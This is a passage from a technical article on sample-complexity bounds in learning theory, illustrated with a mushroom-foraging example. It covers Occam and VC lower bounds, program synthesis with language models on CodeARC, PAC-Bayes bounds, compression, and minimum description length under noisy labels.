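The certificate is much weaker if every candidate makes mistakes. For that case, Singhal and colleagues prove that the chosen program's error exceeds a given level by at most 2√(ln(4k/delta)/(2m)), where k is the number of proposals and m is the number of held-out examples. This requires enough proposals for one of them to reach that level with high probability. With five proposals, 100 held-out examples and delta = 0.05, the bound is 35 percentage points.

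Neither result guarantees that the model will propose a good program. If each proposal is good with probability one half, all five fail about 3% of the time, but if the probability is one in a thousand, they fail 99.5% of the time.

The hash task is an example. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random, and the label is the parity of those bits. With a standard library, the rule fits on one line of Python, so the Occam bound requires only a few thousand examples. But a program that is almost right predicts no better than chance, so the examples don't guide the model towards the right one. No method in the comparison learned the task. The held-out test does at least expose the failure, since a program that guesses at random passes with probability 2^(-100).

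### Choosing which examples to label

All the examples so far were random. Suppose instead that the forager has found one edible mushroom and can describe any other mushroom to the expert, even one that doesn't exist. She changes one of its twenty answers at a time and asks whether the result is still edible. The questions in the rule are those for which the change makes the mushroom inedible, so twenty labels identify the conjunction exactly. The finite-list theorem requires 532 random labeled examples for an error of 5%.

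Before she asks, 2^20 conjunctions are consistent with her edible mushroom, and each answer eliminates half of the remaining ones. Chan and Cotterell extend this idea from conjunctions to Python programs, with a language model's probabilities as the prior. Their learner first draws a pool of unlabelled inputs from the distribution. It groups programs that give the same outputs on the whole pool and adds up their weights. It then repeatedly picks the input whose output should be most informative, gets the correct output, and removes the groups that disagree with it. It stops when one group holds more than half of the remaining weight.

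Let p be the target's weight, and suppose every answer carries at least g bits of information, which means that the learner gave no possible answer a probability above 2^(-g). Each answer then multiplies the weight of the target's group by at least 2^g. After at most

(1/g) × log2(1/(2p)) + 1

answers, rounded down, some group has more than half the weight. For a target with a weight of one in a billion, this is 29 answers if g = 1 and 42 if g = 0.7. Random examples require 507 labels at epsilon = 0.05 and 2,533 at epsilon = 0.01. The learner that chooses its queries needs a pool of the same size, but most of the pool can stay unlabelled.

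The saving depends on the condition about g. If there are 1,000 equally likely rules and each accepts a different one of 1,000 mushrooms, the answer to the forager's first question is almost certainly "inedible", whichever mushroom she asks about. That answer eliminates one rule and gives her only 0.0014 bits. She may need 999 questions, however she chooses them.

Chan and Cotterell tested their learner on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions. The learner starts with one input-output example of a function and may see up to 30 in all. They compared it with an agent based on the same language model, which chooses its own queries and decides when to stop. The agent may also submit two candidate programs and receive a counterexample if they are wrong.

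| Language model | Agent: correct | Chosen queries: correct | Agent: examples used | Chosen queries: examples used | Correct among runs in which one group won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 19.0 | 15.8 | 33% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 16.6 | 12.9 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 11.1 | 10.8 | 48% |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 13.3 | 5.9 | 28% |
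| Ministral-8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 | 29% |

The new method was more accurate for five of the six models. With ten starting examples, its largest gain was 22 percentage points, for Olmo3-7B. Choosing the queries carefully accounts for little of the improvement. When Chan and Cotterell picked queries at random but kept the rest of the method, it was about as accurate and used about one more example per run.

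The theory predicts a larger saving when the learner has many rules to separate, but these runs were short, and those that returned a program used fewer than three examples on average. In 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, none of the sampled programs fitted the answers, a problem that choosing different queries cannot fix.

The last column of the table, calculated from Chan and Cotterell's counts, shows the effect of the models' overconfidence. If their probabilities were accurate, a group with more than half the weight would be the right one more than half the time, but for every model, the returned program was correct less than half the time. The learner is wrong exactly when a group with more initial weight than the target's survives every query. An overconfident model often gives one wrong group so much weight that the learner stops before an answer can rule it out. The benchmark's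 tester also accounts for part of the shortfall, because it searches for inputs on which a program fails, including ones that rarely occur in the pool.

Answers to chosen queries can't guarantee the returned program's accuracy the way random examples do. The Occam bound for this method applies to programs that agree with the target on the whole pool, but the learner has checked only the few inputs it asked about. The forager can test the program on a fresh random sample. If it classifies 100 new mushrooms correctly, its error is at most 3.0%, with 95% confidence, however the learner found it.

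*Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) replaces the expert with a language model, so it needs no new labels. The model predicts the outputs for selected test inputs, and the learner uses these predictions to choose among candidate programs. But a single wrong prediction can eliminate the correct program, and Chan and Cotterell's theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes that every answer is correct.

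## How close the bound comes to the number really needed

The forager's 532 mushrooms are enough for any conjunction over twenty questions, in any forest, but she may need fewer. A sample size is *tight in the worst case* if, for some target and some distribution, no learner could succeed with many fewer examples. The same sample size can be far larger than a particular rule and forest require, and the Occam bound often is.

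### What no learner can avoid

Lower bounds on the number of examples use the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. For conjunctions over twenty questions, this dimension is at least 20. Conjunctions can label twenty mushrooms in every possible way if each mushroom has a no to a different question and a yes to all the others. The forager can reject any group of them and accept the rest by requiring a yes to only the questions on which a mushroom in that group has a no.

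Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that every learner for a class of VC dimension d ≥ 2 needs at least

(d - 1) / (32 × epsilon)

examples, if epsilon is at most 1/8 and delta at most 1/100. Their proof builds a difficult forest from d mushrooms that the class can label in every way. One of them is common, with probability 1 - 8 × epsilon, and the other d - 1 share the remaining 8 × epsilon equally. A basket of (d - 1)/(32 × epsilon) mushrooms contains only (d - 1)/4 of the rare ones on average, so there is a fair chance that at least half of the rare kinds are missing from it.

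If a coin toss decides the label of each rare kind, any learner mislabels half of the missing kinds on average. That is at least a quarter of all the rare kinds, so the average error is at least 2 × epsilon. The error can't exceed 8 × epsilon, the total probability of the rare kinds, so to average that much it must be above epsilon more than one time in seven. The rest of the proof shows that this makes the overall risk greater than delta. Some set of labels must be at least as bad for the learner as the coin tosses are on average, and the class contains a rule that gives those labels. The argument applies however long the learner computes and whatever form its hypothesis takes.

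A second lower bound comes from the confidence. Suppose two rules agree about a common mushroom but disagree about one whose probability is just over epsilon. If the forager never draws the second kind, she can't tell which rule is right. Blumer and colleagues showed that she therefore needs at least ((1 - epsilon)/epsilon) × ln(1/delta) examples. Together, the two results give a lower bound of roughly

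max((d - 1)/(32 × epsilon), ln(1/delta)/epsilon).

For twenty questions, epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, the first term is 12 examples and the exact form of the second is 88. The number of examples the forager really needs is therefore between 88 and 532. With 1,000 questions, the first term is 625, and the finite-list theorem gives 22,065. Part of this gap comes from the constant 32, which Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not seriously try to optimise. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved it by a factor of 8/3, which raises 625 to 1,665.

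### Counting rules and counting labellings

The upper bound grows with log2|H|, the number of bits needed to number the rules, and the lower bound grows with d. For inputs of n bits, the two are related by

d ≤ log2|H| ≤ n × d.

The left side holds because labelling d inputs in every possible way takes 2^d different rules. The right side holds, up to a tiny correction, because a class of VC dimension d can label any m inputs in at most m^d + 1 ways, and there are only 2^n inputs. The next table shows how much the two can differ for twenty questions.

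| Class | log2 of the number of rules | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that depend only on the number of yes answers | 21 | 21 |
| Conjunctions | 31.7 | at least 20 |
| Linear threshold rules | 190 to 400 | at most 21 |
| Cut-offs on a 20-bit number | 20 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the number of bits and the VC dimension are close, so no learner can improve on the counting bound by more than a constant factor. Li and colleagues point out that this holds for every consistent learner whenever log2|H| is at most a constant times d.

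For linear threshold rules, the number of bits grows like n^2 and the VC dimension only like n. Blumer and colleagues proved that any consistent learner that returns a rule from the class meets the PAC guarantee with

max((4/epsilon) × log2(2/delta), (8d/epsilon) × log2(13/epsilon))

examples. For 1,000 questions this is 1.3 million, compared with 13.9 million from counting 2^(n^2) rules. The constants are large, though, and below 94 questions the counting bound is the better one.

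Ignoring constants, this formula exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about log(1/epsilon). Some classes have consistent learners that need the extra factor. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether a better learner could always avoid it. Hanneke and Xu (2024) report in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* that a 2016 result by Hanneke gives a learner whose average error does not have this factor, but the learner may return rules from outside the class.

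### Programs that contain a table

The same comparison shows that the Occam bound for programs is tight in the worst case. Pinon and colleagues consider a fixed program that reads a string of bits u and, for input number x, outputs the x-th bit of u. If u has n bits, changing u lets the program label the first n inputs in every possible way. If the fixed part takes 1,000 bits and u takes 10,000, programs of 11,000 bits have a VC dimension of at least 10,000, provided there are at least 10,000 possible inputs.

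At epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, the Occam formula gives 152,584 examples for 11,000 bits, and the lower bound gives 6,250. As tables get longer, the ratio of the two bounds approaches 22, or about 8 with Devroye and Lugosi's constant. So no learner can improve on the Occam bound by more than a constant factor for all targets of a given length. This is why Pinon and colleagues can call their version of the guarantee tight.

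The proof uses targets whose labels are set by independent coin tosses, so each label gives no information about the others. The forager's rule is very different, as are most rules anyone would want to learn. For those rules, the bound can be loose in several ways.

### Bits that hardly matter

Suppose another kind of mushroom is edible when its cap is at least a certain width, and the forager's instrument gives the width as a 32-bit number. There are 2^32 possible cut-offs, so naming one takes 32 bits. At epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, the Occam bound requires 536 mushrooms.

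A direct argument gives a much smaller number. Let the forager use the width of the narrowest edible mushroom in her basket as her cut-off. (If there is none, she rejects everything.) Her cut-off is never too low, so she can only go wrong on mushrooms between the true cut-off and her own. Starting at the true cut-off, mark off a strip of widths that is just large enough to have probability epsilon. If any mushroom in the basket falls in the strip, her cut-off is in the strip too, and her error is at most epsilon. All m mushrooms miss the strip with probability at most e^(-epsilon × m), which is below delta when

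m ≥ ln(1/delta) / epsilon.

This comes to 93 mushrooms. By the confidence bound above, no learner can guarantee success with fewer than 88.

The saving doesn't depend on her cautious choice of cut-off. Other consistent learners may set the cut-off too low, so we add a second strip below the true value to cover that case. The probability that the sample misses at least one strip is at most 2 × e^(-epsilon × m), so 106 mushrooms are enough for any consistent learner, including one that picks the shortest description.

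The Occam bound is five times as large because the union bound adds up the chances that each of some four billion bad cut-offs fits the basket, as though these were separate risks. But if a cut-off far above the true one fits the basket, so does every cut-off between them. The sum can therefore be replaced by the probabilities of two events, one on each side of the true cut-off.

The bound is close to the number needed when a list of the same length contains unrelated rules. Suppose that nothing in the forest is edible, and that each of 2^32 wrong rules independently accepts just over 5% of the mushrooms. The probability that at least one wrong rule fits the whole basket stays above 1% until the 523rd mushroom, so a consistent learner that returns a wrong rule whenever it can needs almost all of the 536 examples. Langford proves that the Occam bound cannot be improved without extra information.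 For the cut-offs, that information is that neighbouring rules nearly agree.

The gap grows when the widths are measured more precisely. With 64-bit widths, the Occam bound rises to 980 mushrooms, while the direct argument still gives 93. That figure holds even when the cut-off is an arbitrary real number, which may have no finite description.

A better language recovers part of the loss. Suppose each codeword uses five bits to give the number of binary digits in the cut-off, from 1 to 32, followed by the digits themselves. A cut-off with all 32 digits now takes 37 bits, and the before-data bound rises to 606 mushrooms. But the learner can return any cut-off between the widest inedible mushroom and the narrowest edible one, and it chooses the one with the fewest digits. If widths are spread evenly, the gap between those two mushrooms after 300 examples is typically about 1/150 of the whole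 range, and a gap of that size always contains a number with eight digits. The rule then takes 13 bits, and the after-data bound on its error is 4.5%.

Rules with several numbers show the same pattern. Blumer and colleagues give the example of "medium build", defined as a weight from 150 to 185 pounds and a height from 5'4" to 6'0". The learner returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. An argument using four strips, one along each side, shows that (4/epsilon) × ln(4/delta) examples are enough, which is 480 here. Writing the four limits as 32-bit numbers takes 128 bits, for which the Occam bound is 1,867 examples.

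### Many descriptions of one rule

The Occam bound uses the weight of a single codeword, but a rule can have many, and we can add up their weights, as Chan and Cotterell did for programs. In the forager's list language, a rule with twenty conditions takes 125 bits. The conditions can be in any order, so the rule has 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10^18 codewords, which together have at least the weight of a single 64-bit codeword. If the learner returns the consistent rule with the greatest total weight, 979 examples are enough for this target instead of 1,825. The forager's three-condition rule has only six orderings, so its bound drops only from 411 examples to 376.

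*PAC-Bayes bounds* also add up the weights of different rules. They start from a prior, as before, but bound the average error of a group of rules instead of the error of one. For consistent rules, the proof takes only a few steps.

A rule with error p fits m examples with probability at most e^(-p × m). Let a rule's score be its weight times e^(p × m) if it fits the examples, and zero otherwise. Each rule's average score over random samples of m examples is at most its weight. The weights sum to at most 1, so the total score averages at most 1 and exceeds 1/delta with probability at most delta.

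Now take any group of consistent rules with total weight W. Except with probability delta, the weighted average of e^(p × m) over the group is at most 1/(delta × W). The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, so taking logarithms gives

average error ≤ (ln(1/W) + ln(1/delta)) / m.

If the group is a single codeword, W is 2^(-|h|) and this is the Occam bound. If the group consists of all codewords for one rule, the average is that rule's error.

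For the cap widths, suppose every 32-bit cut-off has the same weight and the group is all cut-offs that fit the basket. If the widths are spread evenly, about 1% of the cut-offs still fit after 185 mushrooms. The numerator is then ln 100 + ln 100, and the average error is at most 5.0%. The Occam bound needs 536 mushrooms to get that low. Using 64-bit widths would no longer change the result, because the same 1% of cut-offs would fit.

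The result depends on the prior. If nearly all caps in the forest were almost the same width, far fewer than 1% of the cut-offs would fit, and the bound would be weaker. The bound also applies to a forager who draws a fresh cut-off at random from the group each time she meets a mushroom. A particular cut-off in the group may do worse than the average.

In the general form, the learner may choose any distribution Q over the consistent rules after seeing the data. The term ln(1/W) then becomes the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the prior to Q, which is the average, under Q, of ln(Q(h)/prior(h)). It is small when Q is spread over many rules that already had substantial weight. Other versions allow training errors. Langford reports that PAC-Bayes bounds have given practical results for support vector machines and neural networks, where a single hypothesis takes so many bits to describe that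 the Occam bound would be useless.

### Output that is longer than it needs to be

Some fast learners return hypotheses much longer than the target, and the Occam bound increases with each extra bit. Li and colleagues replace the hypothesis's length with its Kolmogorov complexity given the target, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the hypothesis with the target as an additional input.

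If the learner's hypothesis can always be described in at most k bits given the target, about (k ln 2 + ln(1/delta))/epsilon examples are enough, even if the learner doesn't know the target. The target is fixed before the examples arrive, so the list of hypotheses that a k-bit program can produce from it is fixed too, and it has about 2^k entries.

The elimination method's saving on long conjunctions, described earlier, is an example. When the target uses all but √n of the n questions, describing the output takes √n × log2(3) bits plus a constant, instead of n × log2(3) bits, so the sample size drops from order n/epsilon to order √n/epsilon.

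Li and colleagues' other example is DNA sequencing. The target is a string of 3 billion letters, about the length of a human genome, and each example is a fragment of 500 letters from a random place in it. The learner must find a string that contains all the fragments. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so laboratories used a greedy method that repeatedly merges the two fragments with the largest overlap. Following a widely believed conjecture, Li and colleagues assume that the result is at most twice as long as the shortest possible string. It then has at most 6 billion letters, which take 12 billion bits at two bits per letter.

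Given the true genome, the merged string has a much shorter description. We line up the fragments along the merged string and divide them into groups, so that every fragment in a group overlaps the group's first one. The first fragments of different groups don't overlap, so there are at most 6 billion/500 = 12 million groups. To rebuild a group, we need only its first and last fragments and how they fit together. Each fragment's position in the genome takes about 31.5 bits and the fit takes another 9, so each group takes 72 bits. The whole string takes about 860 million bits.

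Li and colleagues calculate that the sample size falls by a factor of about 7. Their calculation still multiplies the length of the shorter description by two bits per letter, although that length is already in bits. Without this extra factor of 2, the sample size falls by a factor of about 14.

The bound is still loose. At epsilon = 0.05, the bound for 860 million bits is about 12 billion fragments, four times the number of places where a fragment can start. If all places are equally likely, a plain list of the fragments seen would have an error of about 5% after 9 billion fragments.

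This version of the bound also can't certify a hypothesis's accuracy after the data are seen, because describing the hypothesis in terms of the target requires knowing the target. Its only use is to explain in advance why a method that outputs long hypotheses needs fewer examples than their length suggests.

### One forest instead of the worst one

The PAC guarantee has to hold in every forest, and the worst forest can differ with the sample size. Suppose the target and one other rule disagree only about a rare kind of mushroom, which turns up with probability p, and the learner returns the wrong rule whenever both fit the examples. Its average error after m examples is p × (1 - p)^m. For 500 examples, the worst value of p is about 1/500, which gives an average error of 0.07%. For 5,000 examples, it is about 1/5,000, which gives 0.007%. The worst-case average error falls in proportion to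 1/m.

If a forager stays in one forest where p is 1/500, her average error after 5,000 mushrooms is 0.000009%, about 800 times smaller than the worst case for that many mushrooms. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes the PAC bound as the upper envelope of all such learning curves. This envelope can fall like 1/m even if every individual curve falls exponentially. The paper cites experiments by Cohn and Tesauro from the early 1990s in which error fell much faster than PAC theory predicted.

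Bousquet and colleagues ask how fast the error must fall on each fixed distribution, when the constants may depend on that distribution. They prove that, except for trivial classes, the best learner's error falls either exponentially, like 1/m, or arbitrarily slowly. It falls exponentially for every finite class. For cut-offs on the real line it falls like 1/m, so the PAC rate is right for them even on a single distribution.

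Hanneke and Xu studied learners that may return any consistent rule from the class, and judged them by the worst such choice. Their error falls exponentially only if the class is finite. Otherwise it falls like 1/m or log(m)/m, or arbitrarily slowly if the VC dimension is infinite. Cut-offs on the whole numbers show why a consistent learner can be slow. Suppose the true label is always 0. The learner has to return some cut-off, and if it picks the first number above the largest it has seen, it will be wrong about that number and every larger one. The chance that the next example is one of these numbers can be about 1/m. A learner that could answer "always 0" would make no mistakes.

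The class of all programs has infinite VC dimension, so a badly chosen consistent program can improve arbitrarily slowly. The shortest-description learner avoids this. If the target has k bits, the learner only ever returns one of at most 2^k rules. Let p be the smallest non-zero error among them. The probability that the learner's rule still makes any errors at all is then at most

2^k × (1 - p)^m,

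which falls exponentially. For a 23-bit target and p = 0.2%, it is below one in a million after 15,000 mushrooms, while the Occam bound on the error is still 0.14% at delta = 0.01. This argument requires the target itself to be a program. Bousquet and colleagues also include distributions for which rules in the class only come arbitrarily close to zero error.

The exponential rate doesn't help the forager plan, however, because it depends on p, which she doesn't know. p could be so small that the fast decline begins only after millions of mushrooms. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) extends the analysis to the agnostic setting, where a learner that minimises its training errors approaches the best available rule exponentially fast, faster than 1/√m, or arbitrarily slowly.

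### From learning back to compression

The Occam theorem shows that a learner that compresses its data will predict well. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (1992). If a class is learnable and *closed under exception lists*, then some algorithm can compress its examples. A class is closed under exception lists if, given any rule in the class and any finite list of inputs, we can quickly construct another rule in the class that gives the opposite label on exactly those inputs. Keinath-Esmail lists decision trees, Boolean circuits, finite automata and arbitrary programs as examples. Conjunctions don't have this property, because "gills and wood, except for these three mushrooms" is generally not a conjunction.

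The construction treats the m given examples as the whole population. It draws from them at random, with replacement, and feeds the draws to the PAC learner. With probability at least 1 - delta, the learner returns a rule that mislabels at most epsilon × m of the m examples. The construction then adds the mislabeled examples to the rule as exceptions, so that the rule fits all m examples.

A smaller epsilon means fewer exceptions, but the learner runs for longer and may return a longer rule. For a learner whose running time grows like (1/epsilon)^k, Board and Pitt set epsilon to m^(-1/(k + 1)). The length of the rule and the number of exceptions then both grow at most like m^(k/(k + 1)), which is slower than m.

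Suppose k = 1 and an input takes 100 bits. For 10,000 examples there are up to 100 exceptions, which take up to 10,000 bits, so listing them may save nothing over listing all the labels. For a million examples there are up to 1,000 exceptions, which take at most a tenth as many bits as the labels.

Board and Pitt's algorithm takes delta as an input, and the limit on its output can grow as delta shrinks, whereas the original 1987 definition doesn't involve delta. Keinath-Esmail proves that the equivalence also holds without this dependence on delta.

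Li and colleagues found a different condition that covers some classes without exception lists. A class is *closed under majority-of-three* if, for any three of its rules, it contains a rule that always gives their majority label. Threshold circuits, whose gates compare a weighted sum with a cut-off, have this property because one extra gate can take the vote. Li and colleagues state that these circuits aren't closed under exceptions.

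With m = 10,000 examples, their construction runs the PAC learner three times at epsilon = 1/(2√m), or 0.5%:

1. All examples have equal weight. The first rule mislabels at most 50 of them.
2. Each of those 50 now has a weight of 0.5%, and the others share the rest. A rule with error below 0.5% must get all 50 right, and it mislabels at most 66 of the others.
3. Only these 116 examples count, with equal weights of about 0.9%. The third rule must get every one of them right.

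At most one of the three rules mislabels any given example, so their majority vote is right about all 10,000. If the learner is deterministic, anyone can reconstruct the three rules from the examples it used, so those examples are the compressed description. Their number grows more slowly than m as long as the learner's sample complexity grows more slowly than 1/epsilon^2. Every class with a finite VC dimension has such a learner, if computing time doesn't matter.

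Actual compression can require a very large sample. If the learner needs 20/epsilon examples of 100 bits each, three runs use 12,000 × √m bits. This is less than the m bits of the labels only when m exceeds 144 million.

Both constructions build a new algorithm around a successful learner, so neither shows that the learner's own output must be short. The learner may return long rules and still predict well. Li and colleagues measure compression by Kolmogorov complexity, so even the new algorithm's output can be long when written out.

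They left open whether the closure conditions are needed. For example, their theorem does not cover rules that join any number of conjunctions with "or", where each conjunction has at most k conditions, because the majority of three such rules may need conjunctions of 2k conditions. A learner for these rules therefore still yields a compressed description of the data, but in a larger class than the one it learned. Li and colleagues note that if the hypothesis may take any form, results based on *boosting*, a method of combining many weak rules into an accurate one, give better equivalences between learning and compression.

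## Noisy labels and changed inputs

The sample sizes so far rest on two assumptions: some rule available to the learner gets every label right, and the learner applies its rule to inputs from the same distribution as its examples. The first can fail when experts mislabel examples, and the second can fail when a forager moves to another forest.

### When no rule fits every label

Suppose the expert mislabels one mushroom in ten, at random. Even the true rule then has an error of 10% against the expert's labels, and it will almost certainly disagree with some of the labels in a basket of 400. A learner that accepts only rules that fit every label would then reject the true rule.

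She can instead compare rules by their *training error*, the fraction of the examples that a rule gets wrong. For a single rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that the training error on m examples falls below the true error by t or more with probability at most e^(-2 × m × t^2). As before, rule h gets the share delta × 2^(-|h|) of the failure probability, and solving for t gives h its own margin. So with probability at least 1 - delta, every rule h in the language satisfies

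error ≤ training error + sqrt((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / (2m)).

This is the agnostic form of the Occam bound. It requires only that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and makes no assumption about where the labels come from.

The learner needs many more examples, because m must now be the old numerator divided by 2 × gap^2. The gap is the difference allowed between training error and true error. With a gap of 0.05, the forager's 23-bit rule takes 4,110 mushrooms instead of 411, and her 60-character Python program takes 60,922 instead of 6,093. The requirement grows by a factor of 1/(2 × gap), which is 10 here and would be 50 for a gap of 0.01.

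This is because a few mistakes no longer show that a rule is wrong. Suppose again that the rule "gills and wood" disagrees with the target on 6% of the mushrooms. Its error against the expert's noisy labels is then 14.8%. In a basket of 100, the target makes about 10 mistakes, give or take 3, and the shorter rule makes about 15, give or take 3.6, so the shorter rule can make fewer mistakes than the target. Halving the spread in the training error takes four times as many mushrooms.

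There is a middle ground between perfect labels and arbitrary ones. Langford traces the difference to the variance of the number of mistakes, which falls towards zero as the error does. If N stands for |h| ln 2 + ln(1/delta), one of his inequalities replaces the square root above with

sqrt(2 × training error × N / m) + 2N/m.

If the 23-bit rule gets 1% of the examples wrong, about 1,280 mushrooms are enough for a gap of 0.05.

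The results so far bound the error of a rule the forager already has. To choose a rule, she can pick the one that minimizes the right side of the agnostic bound, a method called *structural risk minimization*. The target is one of the candidates, so the chosen rule's bound is at most the target's. Allowing for the chance that the target's training error might be unusually high adds a second, smaller square-root term. With delta split between the two terms, about 9,550 mushrooms guarantee an error within five percentage points of the target's 10%.

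### Paying for exceptions in bits

Another approach measures both mistakes and rule length in bits. The survey *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes the minimum description length principle, developed mostly by Jorma Rissanen, as choosing the theory that gives the shortest *two-part code*, which consists of a description of the theory and a description of the data with the theory's help.

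For the forager, the data are the labels. Someone who has the mushrooms and her rule can reconstruct every label if she also tells them which k of the m mushrooms are exceptions. Picking out one set of k takes log2 of the number of such sets, which is roughly m × H(k/m) bits. Here H is the *binary entropy*,

H(q) = q × log2(1/q) + (1 - q) × log2(1/(1 - q)),

the average number of bits per toss needed to record the results of a coin that lands heads with probability q. A fair coin takes one bit per toss, and a coin with q = 0.1 takes 0.469. For 1,000 mushrooms with typical numbers of mistakes, the totals are:

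| Rule | Bits for the rule | Mistakes | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gills, wood and no almonds | 23 | 100 | 464 | 487 |
| Gills and wood | 17 | 148 | 600 | 617 |
| No rule, every label listed | 0 | | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Encoding the number of exceptions takes up to ten more bits, which the usual formula leaves out. Dropping the almond condition saves six bits on the rule but adds 136 bits of exceptions, so a learner that minimizes the two-part code chooses the target. The learner doesn't need to be given the noise rate beforehand.

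### Fitting the noise anyway

Suppose the forager still looks for the shortest program that reproduces every label, including the expert's mistakes. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) analyzes this case. A perfect fit is possible only if mushrooms with the same answers always have the same label. With twenty questions, two mushrooms with the same answers will eventually get different labels, so assume she asks fifty and no two mushrooms have the same answers.

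The obvious program for reproducing the noisy labels contains the true rule and a list of exceptions. If 100 of 1,000 mushrooms are mislabelled, identifying each exception by its fifty yes-or-no answers takes 5,000 bits. On new mushrooms this program would do as well as the true rule, because hardly any of them would be on the list.

However, a much shorter program exists. It uses a function that gives each possible mushroom a 1 or a 0 at random, with probability 0.1 of a 1. The chance that such a function gives a 1 to exactly the 100 mislabelled mushrooms among the 1,000 in the basket is 0.1^100 × 0.9^900, or about 2^(-469). A list of somewhat more than 2^469 such functions will probably contain a match, whose number on the list takes little more than 469 bits. The program applies the true rule and reverses the answer wherever the matching function gives a 1.

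The program also has to specify the list. Manoj and Srebro prove that a suitable list exists which works for every basket of a given size with a given number of exceptions, and their program simply searches for the first one in lexicographic order. Running it would take an absurdly long time, but the instruction is short. If the inputs have b bits, the part of the program that handles k exceptions takes

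m × H(k/m) + 3 × log2(m) + log2(b) + a constant

bits. The logarithms add about 36 bits in the forager's case.

So a perfect fit costs about H(eta) bits per label if the expert flips a fraction eta of them, and collecting more mushrooms doesn't reduce this. For programs of up to k bits, the union bound, 2^k × (1 - p)^m, excludes only errors p noticeably above 1 - 2^(-k/m). With k/m close to H(eta), the guarantee levels off at

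1 - 2^(-H(eta)),

which is 27.8% for eta = 0.1. (The formula used in earlier sections, which replaces 1 - p with e^(-p), would level off at 32.5%.) Manoj and Srebro prove that this ceiling holds for the learner's average error in the limit, whether the mistakes are random or not.

If the flips are random, the exact limit is also known. The shortest program uses nearly all its extra bits to encode the noise, so it has almost none left to record which mushrooms were in the basket. It must therefore treat new mushrooms much like old ones, and its answers differ from the true rule on about 10% of them. Its answer for a new mushroom differs from the expert's label when exactly one of the two departs from the true rule, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

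| Labels flipped, and error of the true rule | Bits per label for a perfect fit | Error of the shortest perfect fit, random flips | Ceiling for any kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 0.286 | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 0.469 | 18.0% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 0.722 | 32.0% | 39.4% |

In this case the shorter of two consistent programs makes worse predictions. The program with the 5,000-bit list of exceptions is wrong on about 10% of new mushrooms, while the shorter program, which replaces the list with a random-looking function, is wrong on 18%. Overfitting of this kind, which Manoj and Srebro call *tempered*, at most doubles the error when the flips are random, and in the limit the error always stays below 50%.

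Sometimes fitting the noisy labels perfectly does no damage. Suppose the expert labels four fifths of the mushrooms correctly and tosses a coin for the rest, and the forager can tell which mushrooms those are. The true rule and the shortest perfect fit then both have an error of 10%, because any guess about a fair coin is wrong half the time. Manoj and Srebro did not find a source of labels that raises the error above the values in the third column of the table, and they leave open whether one exists. Their upper bound doesn't cover a learner restricted to fast programs, because the program in the proof is slow.

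### A two-part code that never recovers

The two-part code can keep choosing a bad rule however many examples it gets, even though it doesn't require a perfect fit. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) constructs a problem where this happens. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) gives a simpler version, which carries over to mushrooms as follows.

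Each mushroom is described by an endless list of yes-or-no features, numbered from 0. Rule i labels a mushroom edible if it has feature i, and takes a little over log2(i) bits to write down. Feature 0 matches the correct label 90% of the time. Every other feature matches it 75% of the time, and the features' errors are independent. Rule 0 is therefore the most accurate rule, and it takes only three or four bits to write down.

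A weak rule fits m examples perfectly with probability 0.75^m. Among the first (4/3)^m weak rules, or slightly more, one will probably do so by luck. That rule's number takes m × log2(4/3), or 0.415 × m bits, and it has no exceptions to list. Rule 0 is short, but its exceptions take 0.469 × m bits. After 10,000 mushrooms, the lucky rule takes about 4,150 bits, plus a few dozen, and rule 0 takes about 4,690. The two-part code therefore returns the lucky rule, which has an error of 25%, and the difference in length grows with more mushrooms.

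The same thing happens for any weak error rate below the earlier ceiling of 1 - 2^(-0.469), or 27.8%. Grünwald and Langford's original construction reached H(eta)/2, which is 23.4% when the best rule's error, eta, is 10%, and they had no upper bound on the two-part code's error. Zhu and Srebro prove that the exact worst case is 1 - 2^(-H(eta)).

The agnostic bound still holds for the lucky rule, since for 4,150 bits and 10,000 examples it allows an error of up to 38%. The comparison between the rules goes wrong. The code for the exceptions is efficient if the mistakes are random flips unrelated to the rest of the input. But here you can tell very clearly from the other features when rule 0 is wrong, because a majority vote among enough of them gives nearly every label correctly. No rule on the list takes such a vote. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when, as here, it doesn't contain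 the process that produced the data. If the mistakes really were random flips of the target's labels, a 1991 result of Barron and Cover implies that the two-part code would eventually find a rule as good as the target. Zhu and Srebro point out that even then, no single sample size is enough for every code and every distribution.

Grünwald and Langford's example uses infinitely many independent features, which no real mushroom classifier would have. They also acknowledge that their result depends on the code, and that the failure is less of a risk when code lengths grow faster than log2(i). But *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) reports that Grünwald and van Ommen later found the same failure in ordinary linear regression. They also found that even with a finite number of models, where the method must eventually pick the best one, it can pick very bad ones at fairly large sample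 sizes.

### Changing the weight

A different balance between the two parts repairs the method. Zhu and Srebro multiply the length of the rule by a weight, lambda, before adding the bits for the exceptions. The plain two-part code has lambda = 1. For a best rule with 10% error, their formulas give these worst cases in the limit of many examples:

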